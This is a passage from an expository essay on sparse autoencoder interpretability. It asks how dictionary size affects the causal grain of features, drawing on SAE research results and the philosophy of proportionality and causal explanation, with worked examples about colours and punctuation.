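So far the dictionaries have differed in size and sparsity but shared a goal, which is to copy the activations. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed the goal. Their end-to-end SAE passes its copy through the rest of the network, and training penalises differences in the final predictions:

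$$L = KL(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

Here *y* is the network's normal distribution over next tokens, *ŷ* is the distribution it gives when it runs on the SAE's copy of its activations, and the KL divergence measures how much they differ. A second version also penalises differences in the activations of later layers, because a network might reach the same prediction through different computations. Braun and colleagues trained all three kinds of SAE on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, each starting with 46,080 latents, and compared three SAEs that harmed the network's predictions by similar amounts.

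| What the SAE learns to match | L0 | Latents still in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed about twice as many active latents per token as the two end-to-end SAEs, and more latents overall. Enlarging its dictionary to 76,800 latents did not noticeably improve the trade-off between sparsity and prediction loss, so dictionary size did not explain the gap. Its latents were also closer in direction to their nearest neighbours, with an average similarity 0.17 higher than in the SAE trained on the output alone and 0.04 higher than in the one that also matched later layers. The number of latents in use did not explain this difference. Braun and colleagues take it as a sign of less splitting in the end-to-end SAEs, though similarity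 of direction is only a proxy for splitting.

A plausible reason for the difference is that separating scarlet from crimson helps an ordinary SAE copy the activations even if the network treats the two alike in all later computation. In that case, the separation doesn't help reproduce the network's output, so an end-to-end SAE can use one red latent for both. But the end-to-end SAE's sparsity penalty still favours merging blue and square into one latent, and its loss covers everything the network predicts on the training text. If just one common behaviour depends on the difference between scarlet and crimson, training can favour separate latents for them, even though all the other behaviours depend only on red.

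End-to-end training also has drawbacks. It took 2 to 3.5 times as long, and the SAEs trained on the output alone reproduced the activations of later layers much less accurately. Their latents were also not robust to changes in random seed.

### Some concepts don't fit the design at any size

A larger dictionary can't always make up for an unsuitable encoder. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each SAE design works only for concepts arranged in a particular way. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent has a single flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the rest. A TopK SAE separates concepts by angle, but it uses the same number of latents for every input, so it suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

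Suppose a network represents size along a straight line, with small objects at one end, large ones at the other and medium ones between. Any ReLU latent that is active on all the medium objects is also active on either the small or the large ones, regardless of dictionary size. For a TopK SAE, the difficulty is that no single *k* suits concepts of different dimension. A feature that is just present or absent needs one active latent, whereas the days of the week, which lie on a circle, need at least two.

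Hindupur and colleagues report experiments on artificial data and real activations in which SAEs missed concepts that did not fit the SAEs' design. They also built an SAE, SpaDE, that allows for curved boundaries and concepts of different dimensions, and it found concepts the others missed. They conclude that no single design will be best for all concepts. A ranking of widths for one design may therefore not hold for another, as the different trends for flat and Matryoshka SAEs suggest.

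### Averages and single behaviours

Benchmark scores average over many concepts, so a score can stay flat across dictionary widths even when width matters for every concept. In a probing test with two concepts, French text and lithium, the average would stay flat if gains on one offset losses on the other as width changed.

| | Small dictionary | Large dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Best latent for French text | 95% | 70% |
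| Best latent for lithium | 60% | 85% |
| Average accuracy | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Suppose a small dictionary has one latent for all French text, which a large one splits by topic, and only the large one has a latent for lithium. The two could have the same average score across both tasks, even though size matters a good deal to someone studying either concept. Real scores may hide such differences, since the original sparse probing test averages over 35 classification tasks, from identifying a document's language to identifying a news story's topic. Even when the tasks were all to identify a first letter, Chanin and colleagues found that the best L0 varied by letter.

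Most of these tests also measure how well some latents match a concept that a person has chosen. A dictionary could have a perfect lithium latent even if the behaviour we want to explain depends on whether the text mentions any element. RAVEL, which swaps latent values between inputs, is the SAEBench test that comes closest to proportionality. For example, researchers might transfer values from Tokyo to Paris so that the model places Paris in Japan but still answers that its people speak French. RAVEL selects a separate set of latents for each attribute, so the candidate can be as broad or narrow as the attribute requires. Its disentanglement score was also among the most reliable in Chanin's audit. However, it did best at L0 values above 400, far from the settings where people find latents easiest to interpret, and it covers only a few attributes of cities and Nobel laureates.

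## Must the grain be chosen separately for each behaviour?

RAVEL lets a researcher pick one set of latents for a city's country and another for its language. If explanations in general need such separate choices, each behaviour has its own right grain, and no single dictionary size can be right for all of them. Some researchers have instead hoped for one set of features that would serve every explanation. Others treat dictionary size as a practical choice, and others doubt that latents are the right units at all.

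### A single set of features

Bricken and colleagues raised the hope that a large enough SAE would find a network's "true features". Leask and colleagues say such features would have to form a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete (it leaves out nothing necessary) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller ones). Their stitching experiments suggest that small dictionaries are incomplete, and their meta-SAEs suggest that large ones contain units that aren't atomic. They conclude that no dictionary size yields a canonical set, but they are unsure whether such a set exists.

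Even a canonical set of features would not determine how fine-grained an explanation should be. If a network that pecks at anything red had scarlet, crimson and burgundy as atomic features, the proportionate cause of its pecking would still be the whole group.

One could instead look for a criterion that picks the best dictionary without considering any particular behaviour. The most developed candidate is description length, which penalises extra latents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, credit it with avoiding unwanted splitting, giving a principled choice of width and making the resulting features unique. But two networks could be identical up to some layer and differ only afterwards, so that one pecks at anything red and the other only at scarlet. Their activations at that layer would be the same on every input, so any criterion that uses only those activations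 would choose the same dictionary for both, although the proportionate cause is red in one network and scarlet in the other.

A criterion that also uses the output, as end-to-end training does, can distinguish these two networks, but it must still work for all of a network's behaviours at once.

### A practical choice

Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and advise researchers to try several sizes on the task at hand, such as probing, unlearning or steering. They say their methods do not identify the right size for a given task.

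This is sensible advice about tools. Someone who wants to stop a model from giving weapon-making instructions may prefer one broad latent that catches too much over several narrow ones that miss cases. That preference depends on which mistakes are worse, and people with different aims can reasonably disagree about that.

Explaining a behaviour leaves less room for preference. Suppose two researchers study the network that pecks at anything red. One, with a small dictionary, attributes the pecking to red, and the other, with a large one, attributes it to scarlet. They can settle the disagreement by replacing the network's scarlet state with its crimson state and checking whether it still pecks. Their interests explain why they are studying pecking, but how the pecking depends on colour is a fact about the network.

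### A fact about each behaviour

On this view, the right grain depends on the behaviour being explained, but it is objective once that behaviour is fixed. Woodward's account of proportionality supports this. In *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, he describes proportionality as a matter of how fully a causal claim represents the dependency relations relevant to a specified effect, and he closely connects it with the choice of "level" or "grain".

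The rule of merging values that can be swapped without changing the behaviour makes this idea precise. Let *Y*(*s*, *c*) be the behaviour when a part of the network is in state *s* and everything else is in context *c*. Two states are equivalent for that behaviour if exchanging them never changes it:

$$s \sim_Y s' \iff Y(s, c) = Y(s', c) \text{ for every context } c$$

The groups of equivalent states give the grain at which the behaviour depends on that part of the network. The definition does not refer to any dictionary or researcher. In the punctuation example, producing a capital letter depends on whether the token is a sentence-ending mark, and answering a question depends on whether it is a question mark.

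To explain both behaviours with one set of groups, we have to separate any states that either behaviour distinguishes. That makes three groups, one for question marks, one for periods and exclamation marks, and one for words and commas. No single group now contains all the tokens that lead to a capital. Ten yes-or-no behaviours could require as many as 2¹⁰ (1,024) groups.

Keeping one latent for sentence-ending marks and another for question marks would avoid this with only one latent per behaviour, but Dorrell's condition implies that the best flat dictionary cannot keep both, because the second is a special case of the first. This is the best argument for choosing the grain separately for each behaviour. Whenever one behaviour depends on a general feature and another on a special case of it, an optimal flat dictionary will lack a clean latent for at least one of the two, whatever its size.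 Matryoshka SAEs ease the conflict only where a cut-off happens to fall between the two latents.

Like the merging rule it formalises, the definition is too strict for noisy systems such as real networks. Commenting on Woodward in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, Kinney and Lombrozo make the related point that proportionality counts against lossy compression, in which we accept a coarser causal model that transmits less information from cause to effect. They add that Woodward says far less about nondeterministic systems. The grain is therefore not fully objective even once the behaviour is fixed, because a researcher has to decide how much loss to tolerate.

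### When the coarse and the fine cause are both causes

Shapiro and Sober (2012), in *Against proportionality*, reject the demand that a causal statement mention no more than is necessary to bring about the effect. They criticise two possible defences of it, one based on what causal statements mean and the other on when it is appropriate to make them. Against both, they appeal to the idea that causal claims have the contrastive form "*C* rather than *C′* caused *E* rather than *E′*". On this view, it is true that the target's being scarlet rather than blue caused Sophie to peck rather than not, and also true that its being red rather than blue did.

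The same goes for latents. If ablating the red latent of a small SAE stops the pecking, and so does ablating the scarlet latent of a large one, both latents are causes. A defender of proportionality can accept this and treat proportionality as a standard for explanations rather than causes. Weslake (2013), in *Proportionality, Contrast and Explanation*, does this with the example of a prince who promises to water a plant but eats a biscuit instead, and the plant dies. Had he not eaten the biscuit, he would have watered the plant, so eating it made a difference to the plant's death. We would still rather explain the death by his failure to water the plant. Weslake argues that both causal claims are true but that the failure explains more, because it covers every way in which the prince might have neglected the plant.

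Contrasts alone cannot determine the right grain. Weslake points out that "Eating a biscuit rather than watering the plant caused it to die" is a true contrastive claim, so contrasts don't explain our reluctance to blame the biscuit. A contrast helps to settle whether a causal claim is true, but ranking the true claims requires a further standard.

Weslake also improves the test for proportionality. Yablo considers what would have happened if the target had been red without being scarlet, but the result can depend on which shade would have replaced scarlet. Suppose a network pecks at scarlet and crimson but not at burgundy. If crimson would have replaced scarlet, red would wrongly appear sufficient for pecking. Weslake therefore requires the effect to occur under every relevant alternative. To apply this test, a researcher has to swap in states from many inputs, including some quite unlike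 the original, and decide which alternatives are relevant.

Blanchard reports another example from Shapiro and Sober, in which *Y* is 6 when *X* is 3 and also when *X* is 22. "*Y* was 6 because *X* was 3" seems no worse an explanation than "*Y* was 6 because *X* was 3 or 22". Woodward accepted the point and dropped his requirement that different states of the cause go with different states of the effect. On his revised view, *ScarletMany*, which has a separate value for every colour, is as good as the variable "red or not". Blanchard is not convinced that we should give up the preference for red.

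If Woodward's revision is right, the choice between small and large dictionaries matters less. A researcher with a large dictionary could list all the latents for shades of red, add that any of them produces a peck, and explain the pecking as well as someone with a single red latent. But the list would have to be complete, and the fine latents that Zhang and colleagues collected for each first letter did not cover every case.

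### Which variables are allowed to compete

Franklin-Hall (2014) raises a more damaging objection in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*. She argues that Woodward's original standard cannot favour red over scarlet unless he limits which variables are allowed. For example, a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan, matches Sophie's behaviour one to one, just as "red or not" does, because she pecks at scarlet and not at cyan.

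Interpretability researchers run into this problem when they test too few alternatives. In the punctuation example, suppose someone tests a model only on periods and commas. "Period or not" then predicts every capital and gets a perfect proportionality score, as does "sentence-ending mark or not". Their scores differ only when the test includes question marks or exclamation marks.

Franklin-Hall shows that the obvious repair, preferring variables that cover more of the ways the effect could occur or fail to occur, favours variables that are too broad. Sophie might also peck if someone fed her, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum, so the variable "red target, food, tickling or stimulation" would beat "red target". By the same standard, we could no longer explain a fall in the number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes. We would have to cite a list that also includes floods,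 hunters, rabbit influenza and earthquakes.

Preferring causal relations that hold under many background conditions does not help either, because one can always write the conditions into the variable, as in "red target in good light, or food with enough air circulating". Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need some limit on admissible variables. They could require natural properties, though this is hard to reconcile with Woodward's wish to avoid metaphysical commitments, or they could appeal to human interests. The philosopher John Campbell, for example, prefers variables that people can manipulate.

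Considering only a dictionary's latents would exclude most of the strange variables, but those latents come from training for reconstruction and sparsity, neither of which has much to do with explanation. The best latent in a dictionary may therefore still have the wrong grain. In the punctuation example, "period" would beat the alternative in a dictionary that had latents only for "punctuation" and "period". Combining dictionaries of several sizes adds candidates but doesn't guarantee that the right one is among them. Campbell's limit would not shorten the list, since a researcher can add or subtract any direction in the activations, whether or not any SAE has a latent for it.

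### Combining latents afterwards

If no latent has the right grain, a researcher can build a candidate out of several. Let the union of a set *S* of latents be a variable that is on whenever any member is active:

$$U_S(x) = 1 \text{ if } f_i(x) > 0 \text{ for some } i \in S, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The union of the latents for periods, question marks and exclamation marks has the right grain for the capital letter, although none of the three does alone. This suggests training one large dictionary and grouping its latents differently for each behaviour. Dictionary size would then matter much less.

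But unrestricted unions bring back Franklin-Hall's objection. The union of all the latents that lead to a behaviour will always fit it, and we learn very little from that union. Weslake calls this the problem of cheap sufficiency. For any effect, we can form the disjunction of everything sufficient for it, and tests of proportionality will pick out that disjunction as the only proportionate cause.

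Blanchard offers a way to tell good unions from bad ones. Scarlet and crimson are alternatives, because a target cannot be both all over. Being shown red and being tickled are distinct, because a bird can undergo either, both or neither. Changing a target from red to not-red only requires changing its colour, but switching off "red, tickled or fed" requires controlling all three. So "red" includes all the information in "scarlet rather than cyan" and adds more. The long disjunction loses information, because someone who knows only that Sophie was shown red, tickled or fed cannot infer that a change of colour alone would have stopped her. We can therefore prefer red to scarlet without having to prefer the long disjunction to red.

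The union of the latents for the three sentence-ending marks passes this test, because a single token can be only one of them. If the model also capitalises names, "sentence end or name" combines two distinct causes, because a name can follow a period or appear in the middle of a sentence. When the model capitalises "John" in mid-sentence, removing the name feature would remove the capital, but the union doesn't show this.

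A researcher has to apply the test to the properties of the inputs, not to whether two latents are ever active together. This is because absorption makes the latent for words that start with S and the latent for "short" look like alternatives, although every instance of "short" starts with S.

Weslake lists other possible restrictions. One that suits networks well requires all the alternatives to belong to a single type of causal process. This is hard to verify in a pigeon, but a researcher can trace how a network responds to a period and to a question mark. If different components produce the capital letter in the two cases, the union still describes what the behaviour depends on, but it groups two mechanisms together.

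Even a well-chosen union can be a poor tool for experiments. The union of latents for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles is active on exactly the blue things. On a blue square, though, ablating it removes the shape as well as the colour. A behaviour that depends only on shape would change, and blue would look like its cause. Unions also only make a description coarser, so if one latent mixes two features, no union that includes it will separate them.

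### Features in the middle of a chain

Choosing a grain for each behaviour is harder when the behaviour is itself a state of the network. A feature in a middle layer is both an effect of earlier computation and a cause of later computation, and the grain that suits one role may not suit the other.

Suppose a middle layer represents how a sentence ends, and a later layer uses this to determine whether to capitalise. We could describe the middle feature with four states (period, question mark, exclamation mark, none) or with two (ending or not). The proportionality scores below use the token frequencies from the punctuation example.

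| Description of the middle feature | As an effect of the kind of token | As a cause of the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Four states | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Two states | 0.44 | 1 |

The four-state description better explains how the feature arose, while the two-state description better explains what it did. They explain different things, so they don't yet contradict each other. The two steps also fit together, since each of the four states falls into one of the two groups. For example, a question mark produces the question state, which is one of the states that produce a capital.

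In other cases the steps cannot be combined into one causal claim. Suppose a prompt mentions a blue square, a middle layer has a latent for blue squares, and the model answers that the object has four corners. If the prompt had mentioned a red square, a different latent would have been active, so the word "blue" was a cause of the blue-square latent's activity. If the latent for blue circles had been active instead, the model would have answered differently, so the blue-square latent's activity was a cause of the answer. Joining the two claims falsely implies that the word "blue" was a cause of the answer, because the first claim contrasts a blue square with a red square and the second contrasts it with a blue circle.

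Researchers can make this mistake when they draw circuits, which are diagrams of how latents in successive layers influence one another. If they test each arrow separately, they may draw a path along which no influence passes from beginning to end. They can avoid this by fixing the final behaviour first and counting only the differences in the middle feature that affect it. The final behaviour then determines the grain at every step, but the same latent may need a different grain in a diagram of another behaviour.

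Proportionality also doesn't settle which cause in a causal chain to cite. Franklin-Hall treats earlier and later causes in a chain as distinct variables, and she asks about grain only when variables describe the same thing more or less coarsely.

### Are latents the wrong units?

A more sceptical view is that the search for the right latent starts from a false assumption. Lewis Smith's 2024 post *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, which Leask and colleagues cite, questions the strong hypothesis that everything a network represents consists of features that each have a direction. A weaker form, that many of its representations are like this, is enough to explain why SAEs find so many recognisable latents.

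The cycle for the days of the week in GPT-2 is some evidence against the strong form, and so are the concepts that standard SAEs missed in Hindupur and colleagues' experiments. If a behaviour depends on such a cycle or concept, changing the dictionary size may never produce the right candidate.

This view undermines the search for a canonical dictionary more than it undermines the idea of a grain for each behaviour. The definition of equivalent states applies to any part of the activations, so a researcher can exchange states without referring to latents. Li and colleagues did something similar when they looked for a rotation of the activation space that fitted their hypothesis, but they needed a hypothesis to start from. A list of latents can reveal a feature that nobody had thought of, so a researcher who gives up latents needs another source of candidates.

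Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a valid explanation in interpretability to be "ontic", meaning that it refers to real entities within the model. By that standard, a latent that exists only because of how the SAE was trained cannot be part of a valid explanation, even if its activity predicts the behaviour. One way to detect such latents is to train the SAE again.

### Consistency between training runs

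Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat consistency between training runs as an essential standard for SAEs. They cite a finding that standard SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points sometimes share only 30% of their features. To measure consistency, they pair each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and take the average:

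$$\frac{1}{n} \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} |\cos(a_i, b_j)|$$

Here *M* is a one-to-one pairing, *n* is the number of pairs, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ are decoder directions. A score of 1 means the two dictionaries are the same apart from the order, length and sign of their directions. TopK SAEs trained on a language model's activations reached about 0.80. That average could mean either that four-fifths of the latents are identical and the rest unrelated, or that every latent is about 37 degrees from its partner.

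Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency. Suppose that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most *k* dictionary directions, and that no two different sums of this kind give the same vector. They adapt a theorem on which, given the right examples, any two dictionaries that meet these conditions must be the same up to order and scale. The number of examples in the theorem is

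$$k \binom{d}{k}^2$$

where *d* is the dictionary size. For their small artificial test, with 16 features and 3 active at a time, this comes to 940,800. They used only 50,000 examples, and the TopK SAE still matched the true features with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents with 40 active, the number has more than 240 digits. The theorem therefore shows that consistency is possible in principle, but it gives no guarantee for a real SAE.

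Consistency across training runs helps rule out accidents of training, but it doesn't determine the right grain. A small dictionary might produce a red latent in every run, and a large one might produce scarlet and crimson latents in every run, so both would count as consistent. Song and colleagues could match the number of latents to the number of true features in their artificial test, but nobody knows the number of true features in a language model.

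Inconsistent latents can also describe something real. If an SAE divides a circle of hues into arcs, different training runs may put the boundaries in different places, even though the circle stays the same. A behaviour that depends on hue would then have a stable cause in the network, but the latents that describe it would differ from run to run.

### The cost of separate grains

Explanations at several grains can be accurate and consistent, so researchers need other reasons to prefer one to another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect such reasons from the philosophy of science. They begin with a case in which two teams gave apparently valid but incompatible explanations of how the same model carried out an algorithmic task.

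One of their standards is co-explanation, or how much better an explanation *E* accounts for many observations together than for each observation separately:

$$\text{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give SAEs some credit because one dictionary should account for all the activations of a layer. Using a different dictionary for each behaviour loses part of this advantage. A researcher with a separate set of labels for each of a hundred behaviours would find it hard to see that the same feature drives two of them. Keeping one dictionary and varying only the groups of latents between behaviours would preserve a shared vocabulary, but any absorption or mixing in the dictionary would remain.

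Another standard concerns explanations that someone can adjust to fit anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see a risk of this in the habit of enlarging dictionaries, or allowing more active latents, without a clear justification. Following the physicist David Deutsch, they favour explanations that are hard to vary, which they define as a local maximum of

$$hv(E) = \log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where Acc(*E*) is the probability of the observed data given the explanation, and *k*(*E*) is the explanation's complexity. At such a maximum, no small change improves the balance between fit and complexity.

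This gives a rate for trading detail against predictive accuracy, which proportionality lacks, but the rate depends on the amount of data. In the earlier example, the model capitalises somewhat more reliably after periods than after the other two marks. Treating periods separately improves the prediction by about 0.0033 bits per token. If it takes 20 bits to state the distinction, the improvement makes up for them after about 6,000 tokens. A researcher with 1,000 tokens should therefore merge the three marks, and one with a million should separate periods from the others, although both are studying the same network. Franklin-Hall (2019), in *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation*, proposes a similar balance. On her account, complete explanations cite factors that are abstract enough to need little information and that do much to make the event stable. Researchers must still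 decide how much stability justifies a given amount of detail.

Choosing a grain separately for each behaviour also makes it easy to be fooled by chance. Suppose a researcher tries eight dictionary sizes on one behaviour and keeps the one with the highest score. If all eight were equally good and their scores varied randomly, the highest would on average be about 1.4 standard deviations above the true value. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term fruitfulness for an explanation's success on observations that were not available when it was devised. A researcher can apply that standard by choosing the grain on one set of inputs and then predicting the results of swaps between new inputs. A grain that only happened to suit the first inputs will tend to do worse on the new ones.
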